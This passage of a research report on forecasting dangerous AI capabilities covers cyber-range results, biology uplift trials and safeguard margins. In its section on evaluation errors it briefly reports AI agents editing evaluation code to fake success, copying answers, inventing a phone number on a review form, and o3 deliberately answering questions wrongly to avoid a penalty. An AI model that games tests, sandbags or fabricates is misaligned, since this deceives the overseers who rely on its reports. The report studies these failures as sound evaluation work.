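The one forecast with a clear early result erred in the other direction, by being too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above about 15 hours. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. However, the 95% interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were also compatible with almost no improvement.

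Later figures are harder to interpret. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its 228 tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 20-hour attack is already beyond that range. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

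### AISI's forecasts for hacking

AISI applied the method to its narrow cyber tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It tracked the 80% horizon under its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens.

In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. METR's results for software suggested a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

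AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range is too narrow to serve as a forecast's margin of error, because the estimate had fallen by 3.3 months since November.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and both were far above the two trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit. An evaluator can't find the task length at which an agent starts to fail if the agent completes even the longest tasks available. So AISI could tell that the models were ahead of its trends but not by how much, and it left open whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

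### Complete attacks on two ranges

The Last Ones has about 20 computers and 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as grouped into nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten runs each for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, with each run limited to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, the first completions by any model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck there in the ordinary office-network sections.

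GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May 2026 post reports 3 of 10. The AISI post also reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A trend over release dates cannot show this improvement between checkpoints, because both belong to the same model.

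These runs had a budget 40 times the limit AISI used for its horizon trend. AISI saw no completions below 30 million tokens, so the success rate would have stayed at zero under the limit used for the forecast.

### What the average number of steps implied

As an illustration, suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that a run ended at its first failure. If the agent passes each step with probability p, the average number of steps completed is

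p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

and the chance of finishing is p³². Solving for p from the two published averages gives the figures below.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Implied success at each step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Implied chance of finishing | 22% | 46% |
| Runs that finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Implied average for unfinished runs | 12 steps | 13 steps |
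| Actual average for unfinished runs | 16 steps | about 18 steps |

The last figure comes from the overall average and the lengths of the complete runs. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. That leaves 124 steps for the other seven runs, or about 18 each.

Both models finished less often than the equal-step calculation implies, but their unfinished runs got further than it implies. Hard steps midway or later in the attack would have this effect, because agents would pass the early steps easily and then get stuck. The token limit could have a similar effect. If agents can retry after a mistake, many runs will end because they run out of tokens, not because the agent can't complete a step. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

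The average alone doesn't show where the difficulty lies, and even the point where a run stops can be hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a model that kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

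### How little ten runs can prove

Chance could account for much of the gap between the implied and actual completions. An agent with a true success rate of 22% would fail all ten runs about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 46% would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. The average for seven unfinished runs would also vary by three or four steps from one set of runs to another, so the evidence for hard steps is at most suggestive.

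The success rates are just as uncertain:

| Runs completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. If both had the same success rate and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the later version would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower three times, which is a second sign that it had improved.

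The first completions of The Last Ones are stronger evidence of a jump when compared with the results of all the earlier models. AISI had given Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten full-budget runs each, and four other models five each. None of those 40 runs succeeded. If Mythos Preview had been no better than the others, there would be about a 0.6% chance that all three successes among the 50 runs were its own. So the jump was real, although its size is very uncertain.

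Larger samples would be affordable. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far below the $3,000 to $5,000 that van Adrichem and colleagues estimated. A hundred runs would cost about $8,500. If the true success rate were 30%, they would reduce the standard error from 14 percentage points to about 5.

### When short tasks and whole attacks disagree

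The pass rate on AISI's narrow tasks is another possible surrogate, even without converting it into a time horizon. Among closed models, it tracks success on The Last Ones reasonably well. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. GPT-5.4 never completed The Last Ones, while the other two completed it in two or three of ten attempts. With only three models, though, many different curves would fit these results.

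Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do worse on the ranges than closed models with similar scores on short tasks. In AISI tests published in July 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has few ranges. Even so, a forecaster who used data from closed models to predict success on whole attacks from short-task scores would have overestimated both open-weight models.

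Human judgements of difficulty can also be a poor guide to which tasks models fail. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The human ranking therefore hardly predicted where the models would fail, which is what a time horizon relies on human difficulty to do.

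### How far ahead of trend Mythos was

AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the size of the jump, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined a wider set of about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using an adapted form of Epoch's general capability scale. Some of the benchmarks were new enough that no model had reached the top score.

The index had risen in a straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, so the gap between the two Mythos Preview versions was equivalent to four or five months of progress at the trend rate.

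A forecaster relying on the line would have expected Mythos's abilities around November 2026 rather than April. The interval is wide, so the error could have been anywhere from three months to more than a year. The index is not an independent check on AISI's ranges, because it includes average progress on The Last Ones, which contributed to the jump. Epoch AI could not include the completions of Cooling Tower because AISI did not give the average number of steps.

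The jump also varied by skill. Epoch AI found a large improvement in exploiting known software flaws, but the evidence on finding new ones was unclear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money.

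### Zero Energy, from no completions to all

AISI built harder ranges after April. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded every time they finished a run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. The latter result puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above about 74%, at the same confidence level as the intervals above. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

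Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned, and that no human defenders responded to the attacks. The models might therefore have done worse on the range as designed, though GPT-5.6 Sol never solved even this easier version.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so at least half of its runs needed more than 50 million tokens. Under a 50-million-token limit, like the one in the Halden Freight forecast, those runs would have counted as failures, and the model would have scored at most 50% instead of 100%.

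No published horizon trend could have predicted this result, because AISI's narrow tasks had become too easy by April. Other end-to-end tests were a better guide than GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, Irregular measured average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% on the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore already complete whole attacks about as often as Mythos Preview, which had finished The Last Ones. This was a reason to doubt that its score of zero on Zero Energy meant success was far off, but it did not show that the next model would succeed every time.

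### Which measure gave warning

The horizon trend can be checked against the first completion of The Last Ones, again as an illustration. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. A forecaster could have extended AISI's trends from that figure to predict when a model would succeed in 20% of attempts at a 20-hour attack. The prediction would depend on the doubling time and on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

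| How success falls with length | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, as in the earlier table | October 2026 | May 2026 |
| Constant hazard | December 2027 | January 2027 |

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, so all four forecast dates are too late, by between one and 20 months. The closest date, in May, is partly luck. It assumes that the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is four times shorter, the date becomes August, and if it is six times shorter, the end of February. Both ratios lie within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured on software tasks. The calculation also assumes that Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, and it applies a horizon measured with 2.5 million tokens to an attack that had 100 million.

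Time horizons therefore gave the earliest warning. In November 2025, five months before the first completion, they suggested that agents would complete day-long attacks within a year or two. That was early enough to start work on safeguards, but the forecast was too imprecise to identify which model would need them.

Average progress on the range gave a later but more direct warning. By February 2026, an agent could get through half of a complete attack on its own. This was only two months before the first completion, and the average did not predict when a completion would happen. The equal-step formula would have converted that average into a success rate of about one run in five for Opus 4.6 at that time.

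The completion rate was zero in all 40 earlier full-budget runs, so nobody could have predicted the first completion from it. After that, it was more useful as a sign of what might happen on harder ranges. The Last Ones was first completed in April, Cooling Tower by May and Zero Energy by November. Someone responsible for a network like Halden Freight would have learned more from the first completion of an easier range than from a completion rate of zero on their own network.

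## Whether the test stands for the real danger

Suppose the Halden Freight forecast comes true. The forecaster predicted the test correctly, but the statement specified that nobody would defend the network, and a real freight company may have a security team watching for intruders. The forecast could be right about the range and wrong about the danger. The total error has two parts:

real success rate − forecast = (test score − forecast) + (real success rate − test score)

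If the forecast is 20%, the model scores 24% on the range, and it would succeed 3% of the time against the defended company, the first part is 4 percentage points (24 − 20) and the second is −21 (3 − 24). Better scaling laws, hints or time horizons can reduce only the first part, and a backtest on old scores checks only that part. To estimate the second, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the test. Biology offers the best evidence so far, because researchers have compared results on written tests with what people actually do in a laboratory.

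### High scores on written biology tests

In biology, the worry is mostly about what a person could do with a model's help. Researchers call this "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI.

Written tests suggested that uplift could be large. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described below (METR, 2026).

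*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, were given difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and novices who could also use several leading models got about 17%. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

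On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, the novices' score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. But the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, and only ten novices answered the written and multiple-choice sets.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A forecaster who used the models' score to predict the novices' score would have overestimated it by a factor of about two, even on a written test. The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

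### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of whether this help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

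The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without.

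| Test | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | about 17% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Cell culture in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two studies used many of the same models at about the same time, so the difference between the rows comes mostly from the tasks and the people. The results also surprised experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks.

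Nine completions are too few to show that models made no difference. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. The trial is better evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, which lies well outside the interval.

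The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where it fell just short of statistical significance overall (P = 0.059) but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% succeeded, against 63%; P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

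People with models also got further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but they were no more likely to complete the whole sequence. A forecast that used average progress as the surrogate would have overestimated the number of completions.

### What the trial can say about newer models

One explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If the lack of hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better models might not help novices much.

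*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a second bottleneck in a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who reached this step as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most people seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the end, only 29 were following a plan that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with 21% among the 56.

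The models often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, the trial's result should not be applied unchanged to current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended.

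Newer written tests can't settle the question either. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a laboratory workflow in simulation. These last two tests are closer to daily practice than exam questions are, but neither measures what a novice could do by hand.

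The trial is itself a surrogate. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so success in the trial is easier than in a real attempt. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person might learn to use the models better. The trial also covered only novices, although Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that even novices' lack of laboratory experience is weak protection.

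Danger also does not rise in proportion to uplift in a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes the second part of the error explicit, which few forecasts do.

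### Networks with nobody watching

Cyber ranges are closer to the hazard than exam questions are, because an agent has to carry out the whole attack. The main thing they lack is opposition. On AISI's ranges, no one responds to an intrusion, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Even Zero Energy, with its stronger security controls, had no human defenders.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. If an attack needs n actions that a defender might notice, and each one leads to the intruder's removal with probability d, then

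success on a defended network = success on the range · (1 − d)ⁿ

An agent that completes an undefended range every time may still often fail on a defended network, depending on how likely defenders are to detect each action. Suppose the agent makes 60 noticeable actions along the way and any detection ends the attempt. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being detected, the agent succeeds 74% of the time. If the chance is 2%, it succeeds 30% of the time, and if the chance is 5%, it succeeds less than 5% of the time.

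Defenders could also reduce the benefit of a larger token budget. Suppose half of an agent's attacks need 60 noticeable actions and the other half need 120, because the agent has to retry more often. On an undefended range, increasing the budget to cover the longer attacks raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. With d at 2%, the same increase raises it only from 15% to 19%. The steep gains from extra tokens that AISI measured may therefore be smaller against a company that monitors its network.

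Agents on an undefended range also have no reason to avoid alarms, and some might take far fewer noticeable actions if they had to. Some real companies have little monitoring, so for them d is close to zero and the range score is a fair guide. An evaluator can estimate n for existing runs by counting the actions in the agents' records that standard monitoring software would flag. Estimating d and how agents adapt to it requires runs against real defenders.

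### Why scores can be too high or too low

Whether or not a test resembles the real world, its score may not reflect what the agent can do on the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples by reading logs, the records of agents' actions, and reviewing other evaluators' reports.

Some scores were too high because agents passed without solving the task themselves. In hacking tests, agents found the answers in online blogs. Other agents changed the evaluation code to report success, or copied a bug fix from a project's later history. Even a real success may be worth less than it appears, since the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

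Other scores were too low. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks. Adding tools that a scaffold lacked often improved results by more than 10%. Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in an airline customer-service test had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could do, when success meant passing the same task five times in a row. Evaluators also commonly count a refusal as a failure, which understates the danger if someone can get around the safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. A model might also fail on purpose. In one log, o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty.

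These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different tests. An old public benchmark is more likely to overstate ability, since its answers have had time to spread, while a new and complicated agent test is more likely to understate it, since nobody has yet found the faults in its setup. The errors can distort a forecaster's estimate of how fast models are improving, as well as how capable they are. For example, if evaluators repair a test between two generations of models, the second generation seems to have improved more than it did.

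*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks overstate ability partly because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a company to train on. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work. But they can understate ability too, because an agent may fail a website's check that it is human, or because a budget spread over hundreds of tasks may leave too little for each.

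Their remedy is to give an agent a single long task in the real world, let people remove obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and study the logs closely. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, though it needed one avoidable intervention after forgetting where it had stored some credentials. Building the app cost $25 in tokens, while nearly all of the $1,000 total was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

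An open-world evaluation can show that something is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it would happen. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't rank models and are hard to reproduce, and that human help makes it unclear what the agent achieved on its own. Dangerous tasks are also harder to test this way, because evaluators can publish a real app but can't break into a real company without its permission. If a company agreed to such a test with its security team on duty, the results would provide the evidence that cyber ranges lack.

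### Testing the skills behind long tasks

Another approach is to look for simple skills that every long task requires. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), suggested persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and built short, automatically generated tests for them. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Scores on one test that takes about ten steps also tracked scores on many tests that take hundreds, so it would cost very little to run.

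The correlations are encouraging but not yet strong enough evidence to support reliable forecasts. The researchers' predictions of SWE-bench scores from the short tests were right but had large error bars. A high correlation can also arise by chance when the sample is small and there are many tests to choose from. With ten models, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.99, and picking the best of several tests makes even that interval too optimistic. The short tests may also just measure general ability, in which case they would miss a model with special training in hacking. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that its precursor tests had limited power to predict results on its later tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

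SWE-bench is itself a stand-in for real attacks, so a precursor test that predicts SWE-bench scores well may not predict success at real attacks, especially if the correlation between SWE-bench and real attacks is weak or unmeasured. For example, if a precursor test has a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and SWE-bench has a correlation of 0.7 with success at real attacks, the correlation between the precursor test and success at real attacks could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.89.

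### Predicting uplift, with human trials as checks

Trials like Active Site's are the most direct way to measure uplift, but they are slow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using benchmark scores to predict what a trial would find. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

and suggest estimating it with a regression,

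U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a benchmark and each β is a weight learned from earlier trials. When a company releases a new model, evaluators would put its scores into the formula. They would run a new human trial as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance.

This is a sensible way to use scarce trials, but there are too few trials to fit the formula. The paper's review of public evaluations covers nine studies. Five of them give a total of nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, for tasks as different as answering research questions and planning an attack. The ratios are also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in one Anthropic study of plans for acquiring biological weapons and 1.5 in another.

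In the results from Zhang and colleagues and from Active Site, the ratio for similar models was above 3 on computer-based problems and 0.79 on the core laboratory tasks. The models' benchmark scores would be nearly the same in both cases, so a formula with a single set of weights could not produce both ratios. Each kind of hazard therefore needs its own weights, and its own trials to estimate them.

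The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed. Two more completions in Active Site's model group would have changed it from 0.79 to 1.18. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. This is reasonable in principle but risky when one lucky participant could trigger the warning. Reporting the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio would help.

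They also recognise that a safe task must stand in for the dangerous one, and propose checking whether uplift on the two is correlated. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, but at that level uplift on the safe task would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one, which is far too little for a forecast.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to what some leading biology benchmarks cost to develop, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Adding another model to a trial is straightforward, so one trial could supply several points for the regression, but telling the models apart would require more participants. If success without AI stayed at 6.6%, a one-sided test would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each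 group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Between trials, a company would rely on a formula that might be wrong. METR accepts this risk for models whose safeguards the company can tighten after release, provided that misuse in the meantime is unlikely, but not for releases that nobody can undo, such as open-weight models.

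## Turning a forecast into a dated warning and checking it

Companies that need safeguards in place before a release have to know when to start building them. This requires a forecast with a date and an estimate of how wrong that date could be.

### From an error in the surrogate to an error in the date

Suppose a surrogate rises by g each month and must rise by D more before the dangerous task becomes feasible. The forecast date is D/g months away. If the forecaster has placed the feasibility point too high or too low by d, then

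date error = d / g

Time horizons grow exponentially, so it is natural to measure their growth in doublings. Suppose agents have a one-hour horizon today and an attack becomes feasible at 16 hours, four doublings away. The table uses AISI's two estimates of how fast hacking horizons double.

| Doubling time | Time from 1 hour to 16 hours | Date error if the true point is 8 or 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
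| 8 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| 4.7 months | about 19 months | 4.7 months |

An error in the growth rate matters more here than an error in the feasibility point. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of 8 months when the true figure was 4.7 would predict the date 13 months too late. With the right doubling time, they would have to set the feasibility point at 112 hours instead of 16 to be equally late. The same error in doubling time matters less as the danger gets closer, and shifts the date by only about three months when one doubling is left, so forecasters should update both the rate and the starting level whenever a new model comes out.

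The growth rate can also change after the forecast. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and measured progress on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A danger point 12 months away at the old rate would be about 6 months away at the new one, or 4 to 8 months across the interval. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

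If g is close to zero, a small d produces a large date error. This is a problem for forecasts based on pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend and proposed limits, based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives some of the figures behind his argument.

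| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a gain of 10 capability index points for a 0.028 fall in loss. A forecaster using that rate would have expected a score of 149 at a loss of about 0.842. The o3 model reached that score at a loss of 0.902, so an alarm set at 0.842 would not have gone off.

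Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a loss limit as one part of a wider scheme, but warn that developers could game it. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would be high.

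### How large a margin to leave

A warning level is a value of the surrogate, set below the feasibility point, at which a company begins to prepare. Since at least 2024, evaluators have proposed measuring dangerous abilities on continuous scales for this purpose, because a pass-or-fail test can't show how much room is left. The margin between the two levels has to cover ordinary growth and a model that is far ahead of the trend:

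margin = g·(Δ + L) + J

Here Δ is the number of months between tests, L is the number of months needed to build safeguards, and J is the largest jump ahead of the trend so far.

Suppose a company tests every three months and needs six months to build its safeguards. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, so take J as 7 months of growth for illustration. The margin is then 3 + 6 + 7 = 16 months of growth, or 3.4 doublings at 4.7 months each. If the attack becomes feasible at a 16-hour horizon, the warning level should be about an hour and a half. With J at 13 months, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, the warning level falls to 37 minutes, which the agents with a one-hour horizon in the earlier example would already have passed.

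Future jumps can exceed the largest past one. If a forecaster has seen nine jumps and future ones come from the same distribution, there is a 10% chance that the next will be the largest yet, and a 25% chance that one of the next three will be.

The token budget also affects the margin. At the frontier, AISI's horizon estimate was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. A company that tests with the small budget but worries about attackers with the large one would need to add about 2.8 doublings to its margin.

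How cautious to be depends on the cost of being late. Suppose that each month of having safeguards ready too early costs a, and each month of having them too late costs b. A standard result from inventory planning is that the total expected cost is lowest when

probability of being late = a / (a + b)

If each month the safeguards are late is nine times as bad as each month they are early, the company should accept a 10% chance of being late. If the error in the forecast date is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of six months, the safeguards should then be ready about 8 months before the best-guess date, or 14 months before it if a late month is 99 times as bad as an early one. This calculation replaces the allowance for J, because the spread of possible dates already includes unexpected jumps.

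Companies can estimate a from their own accounts. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Estimating b is much harder, and the assumption that harm grows steadily with each late month is doubtful when a single attack could do most of the damage. The formula is therefore better for comparing policies than for finding an exact date.

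### When a small test budget delays the warning

A margin is useful only if the tests detect that a model has crossed the warning level. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how a lack of money could delay this:

1. Ability follows the trend found by Kwa and colleagues, with horizons doubling about every seven months.
2. The cost of running a task doubles when the time a human would need doubles.
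3. A full evaluation covers everything from tasks that the model completes 90% of the time to tasks that it completes 10% of the time.
4. An evaluator who can't afford this drops the hardest tasks first.

If the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, nearly all the money goes on the longest ones, so an evaluator with a tenth of the full budget can only afford tasks up to about a tenth as long as the longest in the full set.

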